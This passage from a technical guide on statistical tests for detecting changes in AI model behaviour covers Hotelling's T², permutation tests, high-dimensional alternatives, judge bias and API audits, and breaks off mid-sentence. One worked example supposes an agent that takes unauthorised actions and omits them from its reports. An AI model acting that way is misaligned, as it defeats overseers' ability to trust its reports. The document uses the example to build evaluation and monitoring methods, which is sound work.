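A paired test doesn't need the pooled test's assumption of equal covariance matrices, because it uses only the covariance matrix of the differences. For yes-or-no metrics with one response per prompt, equal averages between conditions guarantee equal variances, so only the covariances between metrics can differ. This isn't true of graded scales, where a new system prompt could make scores much more variable without changing their average.

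Suppose the company has 900 responses from the old condition and 100 from the new one, scored on five independent scales. Nothing has shifted on average, but the standard deviation of every scale is 1 in the old condition and 2 in the new one. The pooled variance is about 1.3, mostly from the larger sample. For the difference between two averages, the two variances are

pooled estimate: 1.3 × (1/900 + 1/100) = 0.0144

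truth: 1/900 + 4/100 = 0.0411

The estimate is too small by a factor of 2.8, and the joint test's false-alarm rate is 57%. If the larger sample were more variable, the estimate would be too large by the same factor, and the test would produce almost no false alarms but miss many real shifts. With 500 responses in each condition, neither problem would arise.

The unpooled statistic estimates each condition's variance separately:

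T² = (x̄_A − x̄_B)ᵀ (S_A/n₁ + S_B/n₂)⁻¹ (x̄_A − x̄_B)

Its exact distribution depends on the two true covariance matrices, which nobody knows. Testing for equal averages in this situation is the *multivariate Behrens–Fisher problem*, and the available solutions are approximate. NCSS uses a method from 1986 by Nel and van der Merwe, which compares the statistic with a T² distribution with ν degrees of freedom. If V_A = S_A/n₁, V_B = S_B/n₂ and V is their sum, then

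ν = (tr(V²) + (tr V)²) / ( (tr(V_A²) + (tr V_A)²)/(n₁ − 1) + (tr(V_B²) + (tr V_B)²)/(n₂ − 1) )

where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. In the example ν is about 105, barely more than the size of the small sample, and the cut-off rises from 11.1 to about 12.0. This ν depends on the units of the metrics, so scoring one scale out of 100 instead of 10 can change the p-value. Krishnamoorthy and Yu removed that flaw in 2004.

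Some analysts first use Box's M test to check whether the covariance matrices are equal. NCSS warns that this test is very sensitive to non-normal data, so with language-model metrics it may reject even when the matrices are equal. It is better to collect samples of equal size and use the unpooled statistic from the start, unless a metric counts failures so rare that one sample may contain none.

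### Swapping the condition labels

A *permutation test* finds the cut-off for T² from the data themselves. In a paired design it uses the same coin flips as the max-t method:

1. Average the responses to each prompt within each condition, and calculate T² from the differences.
2. Flip a coin for each prompt. If it lands heads, swap the labels "old" and "new" on all of that prompt's scores, which reverses the sign of its differences. Then calculate T² again.
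3. Repeat step 2 many times, say 9,999.
4. Add one to the number of relabelled values that are at least as large as the original T², and divide by 10,000. The result is the p-value.

NCSS recommends 10,000 relabellings because fewer give an unstable p-value. In its example, which compares two groups of nine on two test scores, the formula gives a p-value of 0.0003 and a permutation test with 1,000 relabellings gives 0.002.

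The procedure tests the hypothesis that swapping the two conditions' scores on any prompt would leave their joint distribution unchanged. This is true if the scores on every prompt follow the same distribution in both conditions. When the hypothesis holds, the false-alarm rate is at most 5% for any number of prompts, even if failures are rare or scores are skewed.

Relabelling within pairs assumes that the two conditions are interchangeable, which is a stronger hypothesis than equal averages. In a large paired sample the distinction hardly matters, because the relabelled differences have the same covariance matrix as the originals when no average has shifted. With few prompts, a change in behaviour that leaves the averages unchanged can still affect the false-alarm rate.

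The distinction matters more in an unpaired design, where the company shuffles whole prompts between the two conditions. Fogarty (2021) warns in *Prepivoted permutation tests* that many researchers wrongly treat permutation tests as assumption-free tests of equal averages. Shuffling mixes the two conditions, so both relabelled groups have the same mix of variances. In the example with 900 and 100 responses, permuting the pooled T² would give a false-alarm rate of about 57%, the same as the pooled formula.

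*Randomization Inference* (2024) explains that a permutation test using the unpooled T² is exact if the two distributions are equal and approximately valid in large samples if only their averages are equal. The NCSS manual recommends a randomization test when the covariance matrices differ, but that advice is safe only with the unpooled version. Fogarty's more general method uses one minus a p-value as the permutation test's statistic, provided the p-value is already valid in large samples for unequal distributions.

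A permutation test can't correct for dependence between the units it shuffles. In the first example, where each condition has its own prompts, the false-alarm rate would again be about 85% if the company shuffled the ten responses to each prompt as separate units. Related prompts and dependence over time cause similar errors. The test also can't distinguish a change in the model from a change in the traffic or the judge, and it adds no information about rare failures.

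### Small samples and scores from a judge

Arawjo ran simulations to test which statistical methods work for AI evaluations with 15 to 100 items. Standard p-values kept the false-alarm rate at or below its intended level, although they were somewhat too cautious in the smallest samples. The *bootstrap*, which estimates how much an average varies by drawing new samples at random from the observed data, did much worse, and most of its confidence intervals were too narrow. For paired yes-or-no scores, no bootstrap method reached the intended coverage even with 100 items.

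Using real data, Arawjo repeatedly drew 20 items from a set of 120 and compared eight prompts for a small model. The simplest 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true difference only 88% of the time. The simulations did not include T², so they don't show how it behaves with 20 prompts and several metrics, but they are a good reason to be wary of bootstrapping its cut-off in a sample that small.

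His results on model judges are more worrying. In the simulations with rating scales, false alarms were most common when agreement between the judge and human graders was between about 0.80 and 0.90, a range that researchers often call almost perfect. This is probably because a more consistent judge has smaller standard errors, which make a small bias easier to detect. Many researchers rely on high agreement as a safeguard against a judge whose errors differ between conditions.

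In one example, six language models graded 860 student essays on four topics. The average of their grades differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), but the grades from trained human raters did not (p = 0.47). Agreement between the models and the humans was 0.66, which researchers usually describe as substantial.

The remedy that Arawjo recommends is *prediction-powered inference*, which uses human grades on a random subset to correct the judge's average. In a paired design, its basic form for one metric is

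corrected difference = judge's average difference on all prompts + average of (human difference − judge's difference) on the human-graded prompts

The standard error must include the uncertainty in both the scores and the estimated bias. Subtracting the estimated bias and then treating the corrected scores as human grades would make the result look too precise. With 30 human grades per topic, the corrected test on the essays gave a p-value of 0.31. Over 300 random choices of which essays the humans graded, it rejected the null hypothesis 5% of the time.

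The correction is worth the effort only if the judge is reasonably good. If r is the correlation between judge and human scores, the n_h human-graded items out of N are worth about

n_h / (1 − r² (1 − n_h/N))

items with human grades alone. With 100 human grades out of 1,000 and an r² of 0.4, that is 156. Arawjo suggests at least 30 human grades per condition and an r² of at least 0.4. In a paired comparison, people must grade the same prompts in both conditions.

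His software, evalstats, doesn't yet offer a corrected test for several metrics at once. In principle, the company could correct each metric's difference, estimate the covariance matrix of the corrected differences and use both to calculate T². But with ten metrics and only 30 human-graded prompts, the part of the matrix estimated from human grades would be very imprecise, and his simulations don't cover that case.

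## When there are too many metrics for the sample

The joint test has to estimate every variance and covariance from the same prompts that it tests, which means 820 numbers for 40 metrics. As the number of metrics approaches the number of prompts, T² loses most of its power, and eventually it can no longer be computed.

### Why the formula stops working

T² is the largest squared t statistic that any weighted sum of the metrics can produce. Suppose the company has 40 metrics and only 30 pairs of responses. Even if nothing has shifted, it can almost always find 40 weights that make the weighted sum of the differences equal 1 on every prompt, because that requires solving only 30 equations with 40 unknowns. This sum has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of zero, so its t statistic is infinite and S has no inverse.

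A paired comparison needs more prompts than metrics. An unpaired comparison needs at least as many degrees of freedom (n₁ + n₂ − 2) as metrics. Adding prompts solves this problem, but it doesn't help when one metric exactly duplicates others.

*ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, describes an extreme case. Its method estimates a model's benchmark score from a few questions and the scores of earlier models. One rule for choosing the earlier models was to keep those that Hotelling's test could not distinguish from the new one. Each model was a single observation with 12 features, which summarised its answers on other benchmarks. The paper reports that the test "had no power" with 12 features and two samples, and gave identical results for every candidate.

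One observation on each side leaves 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 degrees of freedom. Software can still print a number if it replaces the missing inverse with a pseudo-inverse, which ignores directions without variation. For two observations, T² then equals 2 regardless of the data, with a p-value of 0.999. This could explain the identical results. The rule also treated a non-significant result as evidence of similarity, so a test without power would keep every candidate. The rule's average error was 2.8 percentage points, the same as when Huang and colleagues used all the other models.

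### Power falls long before that

The table shows how the test performs with 20 metrics as the number of pairs falls. Every row has the same noncentrality, λ = 21, which is enough for 80% power in a very large sample, so the rows with fewer pairs have larger shifts.

| Pairs | 5% critical value of F | T² needed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.59 | 33 | 78% |
| 200 | 1.63 | 36 | 76% |
| 100 | 1.70 | 42 | 70% |
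| 60 | 1.84 | 54 | 61% |
| 40 | 2.12 | 83 | 47% |
| 30 | 2.77 | 161 | 32% |
| 25 | 4.56 | 438 | 19% |

The test loses little power with ten pairs per metric, but with two pairs per metric its power falls to 47%. The sample covariance matrix S still has an inverse in that case, and the software gives no warning.

Bai and Saranadasa (1996), in *Effect of High Dimension*, trace the loss to the estimated covariance matrix. Suppose the metrics are uncorrelated and all have a variance of 1. Every weighted sum whose squared weights add up to 1 then has a true variance of 1 as well. In a sample, some of these sums vary less than that by chance. If y is the number of metrics divided by the degrees of freedom, the smallest and largest estimated variances are, for large matrices, about

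(1 − √y)² and (1 + √y)²

If the true covariance matrix has eigenvalues all equal to 1, then with 20 metrics and 100 pairs the smallest eigenvalue of the sample covariance matrix S is about 0.30. With 25 pairs it is about 0.008, and inverting S turns that into a weight about 130 times too large. T² then mostly measures the shift in whichever combination of metrics happened to vary least in the sample. The critical value has to rise to allow for this, so real shifts are harder to detect.

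Even when the number of metrics is only a tenth of the degrees of freedom, the largest estimated variance is 3.7 times the smallest. In one simulation of 40 uncorrelated metrics on groups of 25 and 20, the number of metrics was 0.93 of the degrees of freedom, and the largest estimated variance was about 3,000 times the smallest. For one size of shift, T² detected the difference 24% of the time, while a statistic that doesn't use the inverse covariance matrix detected it 99.7% of the time.

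### Leaving out the inverse

Bai and Saranadasa's statistic starts from the squared length of the vector of average differences, d̄ᵀd̄. Chance alone makes this positive, so they subtract the amount that chance would contribute. Chen and Qin (2010), in *A two-sample test for high-dimensional data with applications to gene-set testing*, give a version for paired designs. It multiplies each prompt's list of differences xᵢ by every other prompt's list and averages the products:

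F_n = Σ_{i≠j} xᵢᵀxⱼ / (n(n − 1)) = d̄ᵀd̄ − tr(S)/n

If nothing has shifted, the lists point in unrelated directions and the average product is close to zero. If there is a shift δ, the expected value is δᵀδ. The one-sided test divides F_n by its standard error, and its approximate power at the 5% level is

Φ( n δᵀδ / √(2 tr(Σ²)) − 1.645 )

where tr(Σ²) is the sum of all the squared entries in the covariance matrix.

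The statistic detects many small shifts well because it adds them up regardless of sign. It is weaker when only a few metrics shift, since the others contribute only noise. Chen and Qin simulated 1,000 measurements on two groups of 30, with six measurements shifted. Their test detected the difference 41% of the time, compared with 84% for separate tests with a Bonferroni correction. They write that the separate tests had less power when six measurements shifted, but in their results that is true only for groups of 10, where both methods detected almost nothing. With 22 shifted measurements and groups of 10, their test detected the difference 55% of the time, compared with 17% for the separate tests.

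Another weakness is that the statistic depends on the units. A metric scored from 0 to 100 would outweigh a yes-or-no metric. The *trace-normalised* form, n p d̄ᵀd̄ / tr(S), where p is the number of metrics, has the same problem because it divides every metric by the same average variance. *A Relativity-Based Framework for Statistical Testing* (Vexler and Landsittel, 2025) compared this form with T² on 15 measurements and 25 observations. When one unshifted measurement had ten times the variance of the others, T² detected a shift 41% of the time and the trace-normalised test 22%. In a second simulation, with heavy-tailed data and equal variances, T² detected a shift 57% of the time and the trace-normalised test 84%.

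Vexler and Landsittel attribute the second result to the heavy tails, but they had also removed the large variance. With normal data and equal variances, the standard formulas give a power of about 39% for T² and 82% for the trace-normalised test. Most of that test's advantage therefore comes from the equal variances and the small sample.

Dividing each metric by its own standard deviation removes the dependence on units. The statistic is then simply the sum of the squared t statistics:

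Q = t₁² + t₂² + … + t_p²

The usual normal approximation for Q and similar sums requires that no single direction accounts for much of the variation. *HDNRA* (2024), a paper on a software package for such tests, lists the exact condition for each test. Safety metrics could easily violate these conditions, for example if the same judge scores every metric and is sometimes strict and sometimes lenient. With 40 metrics and a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, the real false-alarm rate would be about 7% when the nominal rate is 5%, and about 2% when it is 0.1%. *Tests for the mean of high-dimensional data* (2026) calibrates a statistic of this type with the bootstrap instead, but Arawjo's results are a reason for caution in small samples. In a paired design, the company can find the cut-off with the same random sign flips as in the max-t method.

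All these sums also lose the main advantage of T². They give no extra weight to an unusual combination of changes, such as a rise in hedging and a fall in vagueness when the two usually rise together.

### The largest difference, and combining it with the sum

Tony Cai, Weidong Liu and Yin Xia proposed tests based on the largest standardised difference in 2014. In its simplest form, the statistic is

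M = max(t₁², t₂², …, t_p²)

which is the square of the max-t statistic. It works best when one or a few metrics shift a lot and is weak against many small shifts. Cai, Liu and Xia also had a version that first multiplies the differences by an estimated inverse covariance matrix. That version can exploit correlations, but it needs a good estimate of the inverse.

Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Asymptotic Independence of the Sum and Maximum of Dependent Random Variables*, combine the two types by taking the smaller of their p-values. They prove that Q and M become independent as the number of metrics grows, if the correlations are not too strong. The combined test then rejects at the 5% level when the smaller p-value is below

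1 − √0.95 = 0.0253

A Bonferroni correction for two tests sets each cut-off at 0.025 and makes no assumption about how the tests depend on each other, so the company loses almost nothing by using it instead. Either way, the combination detects both concentrated and widespread shifts, though each test has a slightly stricter cut-off.

The large-sample formulas for the individual p-values are less reliable. In one set of simulations with 100 observations and 200 to 600 measurements, the false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% to 8.2% for the test based on the largest difference and from 5.0% to 6.4% for the test based on the sum. Computing the p-values with sign flips avoids these approximations too.

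### Shrinking the covariance matrix

*Shrinkage* keeps the covariance matrix but pulls it towards a simpler one. If D contains only the variances from S, with zeros elsewhere, then

S_w = (1 − w) S + w D

T²_w = n d̄ᵀ S_w⁻¹ d̄

With w = 0 this is T², and with w = 1 it is the sum of squared t statistics. In between, it uses the correlations cautiously. In the example with 20 metrics and 25 pairs, a w of 0.3 raises the smallest estimated variance from 0.008 to about 0.31, so it can no longer dominate the statistic. Another version, which Lin Chen and colleagues introduced for protein data in 2011, adds a constant to every variance:

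n d̄ᵀ (S + kI)⁻¹ d̄

where I is the identity matrix.

Shrinkage is most useful when the metrics are strongly correlated and the shift goes against those correlations. But someone has to choose w or k, and trying several values and reporting the smallest p-value would raise the false-alarm rate. Feng describes a method that fixes a set of values for k in advance and combines their p-values. With sign flips, the company can also choose w from the matrix Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ, because reversing the sign of a whole list xᵢ leaves xᵢxᵢᵀ unchanged. The choice is then the same for every flip, so it doesn't affect the guarantee.

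If the company has thousands of pairs from earlier releases, it can estimate a covariance matrix from them and use it in place of S. Sign flips keep the false-alarm rate correct even if the correlations have since changed, so an outdated matrix only reduces the test's power. For a company that releases models regularly, this is probably the best way to keep the strengths of T² with few new prompts.

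### Choosing metrics in advance

The company can also reduce the number of metrics before the test, for example by keeping the five that matter most for the release decision or by averaging related metrics into *composite scores*. Perlman's results on small subsets support this approach. With five scores and 60 prompts, T² works well again, and so do separate tests.

A composite is good at detecting when related metrics shift in the same direction. If eight metrics are independent and all shift equally, their average has a standardised shift 2.8 times as large as each one alone. With a correlation of 0.5 between them, the factor is only 1.3. Averaging also cancels opposite shifts and dilutes a shift in a single metric.

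Chen and Qin used groups fixed in advance in a different way. They compared gene activity in 37 patients with one subtype of leukaemia and 42 with another. Instead of testing genes one by one, they ran a joint test on each of 575 sets of genes with related functions, and 259 sets were significant after a Bonferroni correction. They also split the 42 patients at random into two halves and compared those. The p-values were close to evenly spread, as they should be when there is no true difference. An evaluator could test groups of metrics, such as those about privacy, in the same way. This would show which group changed but not which metric within it.

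The choice of metrics must not depend on the differences that the company is about to test. Suppose it looks at 40 independent metrics, picks the five with the largest t statistics and calculates T² for those five. The usual critical value for five metrics and 60 prompts is 12.8, but it is valid only for metrics chosen without regard to the results. Even if nothing has shifted, the five largest squared t statistics out of 40 typically add up to about 19, and the false-alarm rate is above 90%.

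Selecting metrics by eye causes the same problem, and so does building a composite from metrics that seem to have moved together. The company can safely base its choice on its policies, earlier releases or a separate set of prompts. It can also use the test data to choose if it repeats the whole selection for every sign flip, because the cut-off then accounts for the selection.

### Forty metrics and 60 prompts

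Suppose the company has 60 pairs of responses, each scored on 40 metrics that fall naturally into five groups of eight. The company can calculate T², but the value has to exceed 235 to be significant. The next table gives the smallest shift that each method detects with 80% power, in standard deviations of the differences. These figures assume independent metrics and shifts of equal size in the same direction. The last column applies max-t to all 40 metrics and the five composites together.

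| Metrics that shift | T² | Largest t of 40 | Sum of squared t's | Five composites | All 45 scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.04 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 1.28 | 0.55 |
| One group of eight | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| All 40 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

The company should use max-t on the 45 scores. This is never far from the best method in the table, whereas each of the others does badly in at least one row. Adding the five composites to the 40 metrics raises the cut-off for t only from about 3.39 to 3.43. The test also shows which metric or group has shifted. The procedure is:

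1. Before collecting data, score every metric so that higher is worse, and assign each one to a group.
2. For each prompt, calculate the 40 differences. Divide each metric's differences by their root mean square, which sign flips do not change, and average them within groups to get the five composites.
3. Run max-t on the 45 scores with 9,999 rounds of sign flips, and report every score that crosses the cut-off.

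If the company also expects many small shifts in different directions, it can add a second test based on the sum of squared t statistics and run each test at the 2.5% level. If it has a reliable covariance matrix from earlier releases, it could replace the sum with a T² based on that matrix.

All of these methods are still limited by the small sample of 60 prompts. For a yes-or-no metric to cross the cut-off on its own, the outcome has to change in the same direction on about ten of the 60 prompts and in the other direction on none, a shift of 17 percentage points. With 240 prompts, the detectable shifts in the table would be about half as large for max-t, and less than half as large for T² because its covariance matrix would be much better estimated.

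## Changes that leave the averages where they were

Hotelling's test compares averages, so it can't detect a change in behaviour that leaves every measured average the same, however many responses the company collects. Some of these changes are harmless, but others matter far more than a shift of a few percentage points in an average.

### Two changes that T-squared misses

Suppose a grader scores each reply for harm from 0 to 1. In the old condition, every reply scores 0.1. In the new condition, 90% of replies score 0 and 10% score 1. The average is 0.1 in both conditions, so the T² test flags a shift about as often as it would if nothing had changed. But the assistant has gone from never causing serious harm to causing it in 10% of its replies.

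The company can detect the change with a different metric, the number of replies that score above 0.5. It should find none among 100 old replies and about ten among 100 new ones. An exact test on those counts gives a p-value of 0.0015.

The second example involves two metrics. Suppose the assistant also carries out tasks as an agent. In 5% of tasks it takes an action without permission, and in 5% it leaves an action out of its final report. In the old condition the two failures never coincide, so the assistant reports every unauthorised action. In the new condition they always coincide, and it conceals every one. With 400 tasks in each condition, the counts could be:

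| | Old condition | New condition |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised action | 20 | 20 |
| Omission from the report | 20 | 20 |
| Both in the same task | 0 | 20 |
| Neither | 360 | 380 |

T² for the first two rows is exactly zero. The correlation between the two failures rose from −0.05 to 1, but T² does not test for changes in the covariance matrix, because it uses the matrix only to scale the differences between averages.

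The company can fix this by adding a third metric, which is 1 when both failures occur in the same task and 0 otherwise. Its average rises from 0 to 5%, with a t statistic of 4.6. T² for all three metrics is 65, above the critical value of 7.9. This T² is about three times the square of the third metric's t statistic because more co-occurrences would normally come with more of each failure, and neither failure has become more common.

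Similarly, adding the product of any two metrics as a new metric means T² can detect a change in their covariance. The covariance is the average of the product minus the product of the averages, so if it changes while the averages stay the same, the average of the product must change too. Adding a metric's square reveals a change in its variance in the same way.

Ten metrics have 45 pairwise products, and adding them all would greatly reduce the joint test's power. The company should add only the combinations it would treat as failures in their own right, such as an unauthorised action that the assistant conceals. It also has to keep the scores for each response, because nobody can work out from the totals how often two failures coincided.

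### Tests of whole distributions

An evaluator who can't name the important combinations in advance can test the wider hypothesis that nothing about the distribution has changed. One common statistic for this is the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD). Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, define it as

MMD = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y)

where x and x′ are independent responses from one condition, y and y′ are independent responses from the other, and E stands for the average over all such pairs. (Many authors call this quantity the squared MMD.) The *kernel* k is a number that measures how similar two responses are. The MMD is large when responses resemble others from their own condition more than they resemble responses from the other condition.

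Every kernel corresponds to a list of features φ, and the MMD is the squared distance between the average features in the two conditions:

MMD = ‖E φ(x) − E φ(y)‖²

The MMD also compares averages, but the list of features it averages can be extremely long. If the features are the company's metrics, the MMD is the squared distance between the two mean vectors, and its usual estimate is the unpaired version of Chen and Qin's statistic. With a *universal* kernel, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

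The choice of kernel determines which changes the test can detect. In the agent example, let the kernel be 1 if two tasks have the same pair of scores and 0 otherwise. Two old tasks match with probability 0.815, two new tasks with probability 0.905, and an old and a new task with probability 0.855:

MMD = 0.815 + 0.905 − 2 × 0.855 = 0.01

The *Hamming kernel* instead counts the positions at which two sequences agree. For the pairs of scores, the expected count is 1.81 in all three cases:

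MMD = 1.81 + 1.81 − 2 × 1.81 = 0

The Hamming kernel compares each position separately, so it misses the change for the same reason that T² misses it on the two original metrics. Gao and colleagues still prefer the Hamming kernel to exact matching for text. Exact matching is universal, but two long replies are almost never identical, so a small sample may contain no matches.

The *energy distance* replaces similarity with distance:

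energy distance = 2 E|x − y| − E|x − x′| − E|y − y′|

For the harm scores in the first example, the average distance is 0.18 between an old and a new reply, 0 between two old replies and 0.18 between two new ones. The energy distance is 2 × 0.18 − 0 − 0.18 = 0.18, even though the average harm scores are equal. The energy distance is zero only when the two distributions are the same. With several metrics, the distances depend on the units, so the company should standardise the metrics first.

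A *classifier test* trains a classifier on some of the responses to predict which condition each came from, then checks its predictions on the rest. If the conditions don't differ, the predictions should be right about half the time. With 200 held-out responses, 113 correct predictions would be significant at the 5% level. The classifier can find differences that nobody thought to measure, but it needs a lot of data. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) write in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* that an existing method based on text classifiers needs too many responses for routine audits and fails to detect quantized models.

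The p-values for the MMD and the energy distance usually come from a permutation test. Repeated responses to one prompt and drifting traffic cause the same problems here as they do for T².

### T-squared against the MMD in simulations

Xie and Xie (2020), in *Sequential Change Detection by Optimal Weighted ℓ2 Divergence*, compared T² with the MMD and with a test of their own, which is based on how often each outcome occurs. They simulated sequences of 200 observations whose distribution changed halfway. Each test compared the data before and after every possible change point, leaving out the first and last 20, and kept the largest value. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, the tests detected the change in these percentages of 500 runs:

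| Change | Do the averages shift? | T² | MMD | Xie and Xie's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten equally likely outcomes to a distribution peaked in the middle | No | 7 | 32 | 52 |
| Bell curve to a sharper-peaked Laplace distribution with less spread | No | 6 | 43 | 56 |
| 20 measurements, with 20% of observations becoming less variable | No | 9 | 16 | 18 |
| Two measurements, with a new average and covariance matrix | Yes | 23 | 90 | 85 |

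In the first three rows, T² detected the change no more often than it gives false alarms when nothing has changed. Xie and Xie write that T² can detect shifts in covariance as well as in the mean, but neither their formula nor these results support that.

The 23% in the last row looks wrong. Xie and Xie report the same 23% when they allow a false-alarm rate of 25%, and a test should detect a real shift more often than it gives false alarms. If the change point were known, T² would detect this shift about 83% of the time at a 10% false-alarm rate. Searching for the change point lowers that figure, but it can't explain why the detection rate didn't rise with the false-alarm rate.

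Another experiment compared two groups of 100 observations, with a fixed shift spread over up to 256 measurements. T² did well with few measurements but deteriorated quickly as their number grew, and it can't be computed for 256.

### Human reviews and their paraphrases

Park, Choi and Jeon (2025), in *Does a Large Language Model Really Speak in Human-Like Language?*, applied T² and the energy test to real text. They collected 32,084 hotel reviews and about 42,000 single sentences from news articles and two sets of questions. GPT-3.5 paraphrased every text at five *temperatures*, settings that control how randomly a model chooses words. The researchers used an embedding model, which places texts with similar meanings close together, to turn each text into 1,536 numbers, and then reduced the number of dimensions.

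Four collections and five temperatures make 20 comparisons between the human texts and their paraphrases. T² and the energy test both found a significant difference in all 20. Each collection has between 8,000 and 32,000 texts, so these results don't show which test is more sensitive.

The more revealing comparison was between two sets of paraphrases that the same model had produced from the same texts at the same temperature. About one test in 20 should reject at the 5% level in this case, but T² rejected in 16 of the 20 comparisons and the energy test in 15, mostly with the smallest p-values the study reports. Chance can't explain that many rejections, so perhaps the two sets differed in some way the study does not describe, such as a change to the model between runs or a difference in how the researchers processed the texts.

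Park and colleagues conclude that the standard tests reject too easily, and they propose a test that compares how the texts cluster. Their test did better on the paired paraphrases but still rejected in 24 of 80 cases, six times as often as it should. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether T² or the energy test is better, but it shows why an evaluator should compare a model with itself before trusting any test on embeddings.

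### Checking whether a service still runs the same model

Many people use language models that companies run on their own servers. A company might quietly switch to a compressed version to save money, and several researchers have built tests to detect this. These tests are meant to detect any change, so they should test the wider hypothesis that the whole distribution of outputs is the same, not just the averages.

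Gao and colleagues use the MMD with the Hamming kernel. In their simulations, a model continued 25 passages from Wikipedia for up to 50 tokens (words or parts of words). With an average of ten samples per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed models and models whose output contained a hidden watermark. It had much less power to detect a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, a very mild form of compression. It could usually detect extra training on 1,000 examples of computer code, even though the prompts were unrelated to code.

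They then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave outputs that differed from those of Meta's published weights, whether those weights were run at 32-bit or 16-bit precision. The test had a false-alarm rate of 1%, so fewer than one of the 31 services would be expected to differ by chance. One company's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model.

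The rank-based test from Zhu and colleagues needs only one response per prompt from the service, but the evaluator must have a copy of the true model:

1. Send 100 ordinary user prompts to the service once each, and to the copy 100 times each.
2. For every reply, look up how highly the copy ranked each token among its predictions, and average the logarithms of these ranks.
3. Find where the service's score falls among the copy's 100 scores for the same prompt, as a number from 0 to 1.
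4. Test whether these 100 numbers are evenly spread, as they should be if the models are the same.

Zhu and colleagues mixed responses from an altered model into those from the true one and averaged each test's power over all proportions from 0 to 100%. For system prompts that secretly switch off a model's safety rules, the rank-based test averaged 86% to 90% power and the MMD test 75% to 82%, with the same number of responses. For models compressed to 4 bits, the rank-based test averaged 39% to 64% and the MMD test 21% to 63%. Neither test could reliably detect compression to 8 bits.

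As *DiFR* (2025) explains, both methods check only that the outputs fit the reference model's distribution. A stricter check would rerun the model with the same random seed and compare the outputs themselves.

The method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) needs far fewer responses. It looks for prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied to be the model's first token. At temperature zero, a model normally gives the same first token every time, but on these prompts it switches between the two. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and the model then gives only one of them.

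Their test compares three new samples on each of five such prompts with 50 earlier samples per prompt. Three samples from a two-way tie will all match by chance a quarter of the time, so the researchers average the differences over the five prompts to avoid the many false alarms a single prompt would give. In tests on nine small models, a changed model scored higher than an unchanged one about 90% of the time. The best earlier method that used only the output text cost about 30 times as much for a similar result. Methods that track token probabilities perform slightly better, but many services do not reveal those probabilities. Among 53 commercial services that Chauvin and colleagues followed for 23 days, eight appeared to change, and one provider confirmed in its public log that it had replaced the model.

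Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, tested current models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Their method asks a service to pick a letter, number or colour from a short list, because models differ in how often they pick each option. A full audit, which cost less than five cents, asks each of five questions 50 times and compares the answer frequencies with those in 1,000 stored responses per question from a trusted source. For four models they examined closely, the audit was right more than 99.5% of the time when the service was running either the promised model or one of 15 others. With only ten responses per question, it was right 91.5% of the time for GLM-5.3 and 97.8% for DeepSeek Flash.

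We can't rank these methods by their published power, because they were tested on different changes. Replacing a whole model is much easier to detect than compressing it slightly.

### Testing the effect of a change to a prompt

In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025), Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar ask whether changing a prompt changes the distribution of a model's responses, which is closer to the company's question. For example, someone might ask for a treatment recommendation, then change the patient's gender and ask again. A single pair of answers reveals little, because the model's answers vary even when the prompt stays the same.

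The method samples many responses to each version of the prompt and uses an embedding model to measure how similar they are in meaning. Similarities among responses to the original prompt show how much the answers vary by chance. If responses to the changed prompt are less similar to the original responses than those are to each other, the change has had an effect. The method gives an effect size and a p-value, and can correct for testing several changes.

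Each response enters many of these similarities, so they aren't independent. A permutation test would have to shuffle whole responses instead of individual similarities.

A significant result can reflect a desirable change. Rauba and colleagues want a model's recommendation to change when the medical facts change, and to stay the same after a typo in the patient's name. The evaluator has to decide beforehand which input changes should affect the output. The method also assumes that texts which people judge equally similar are equally far apart in the embedding. This assumption could easily fail in medicine, where two recommendations may differ only by one digit in a dose.

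### Broad tests or chosen metrics

A test that can detect any change will also detect changes that no safety metric records. One service in the study by Zhu and colleagues left out the space at the start of each reply, and the MMD test found a difference in every trial. After the researchers restored the space, the test found a difference in only 21% of trials.

Instructions about style can have the same effect. Miao and colleagues changed only the system prompt or other settings, not the model. When they told DeepSeek Flash to answer directly, use lowercase or reply in a structured data format, the audit rejected at least 99% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was less sensitive, and at least 69% of its audits passed after minor changes such as a neutral system prompt.

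The size of the MMD is not a good guide to how much a change matters either. On a set of programming problems, Gao and colleagues found only a moderate relation between the MMD and the difference in accuracy (R² = 0.39). Some pairs of services gave very different answers but were almost equally inaccurate, with one writing incorrect code and the other producing nonsense.

A broad test on the text would be almost useless for the company's new system prompt. The prompt is meant to change how the assistant replies, so the test would probably reject whether or not safety had changed. With T² on chosen metrics, differences in wording don't matter unless they affect the grader's scores. But T² also misses any harm that the metrics don't cover. For example, if the new prompt made the assistant encourage lonely users to depend on it, and no metric measured that, T² would not detect the change. A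 broad test might reject, but a missing space could produce the same p-value.

Broad tests are more useful when nothing should have changed, such as after a move to new servers. If a test rejects the null hypothesis, people can read the replies or have a language model describe the differences, as Pope and colleagues do.

A compromise is to apply the energy distance or a universal-kernel MMD to the list of safety scores instead of the text. Either could detect the changes in both examples from the start of this section, and a missing space would affect neither unless it changed the grader's scores. The company should probably run such a test alongside T² or max-t, with a 2.5% false-alarm rate for each, because tests of whole distributions can be weak at detecting simple shifts, as in the experiments by Dima and colleagues.

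Even a broad test can detect only changes that appear on the prompts it uses. If a change affects 1% of prompts, a random set of 25 will contain none of the affected prompts 78% of the time.

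## Testing again and again after release

A company that has released its assistant will want to keep testing it, because the model, the system prompt or the software that serves it may change later. Hotelling's test controls the false-alarm rate of a single comparison. If the company repeats the test on new responses every day at the 5% level, and nothing ever changes, it gets a false alarm every 20 days on average. The chance of at least one within a month is

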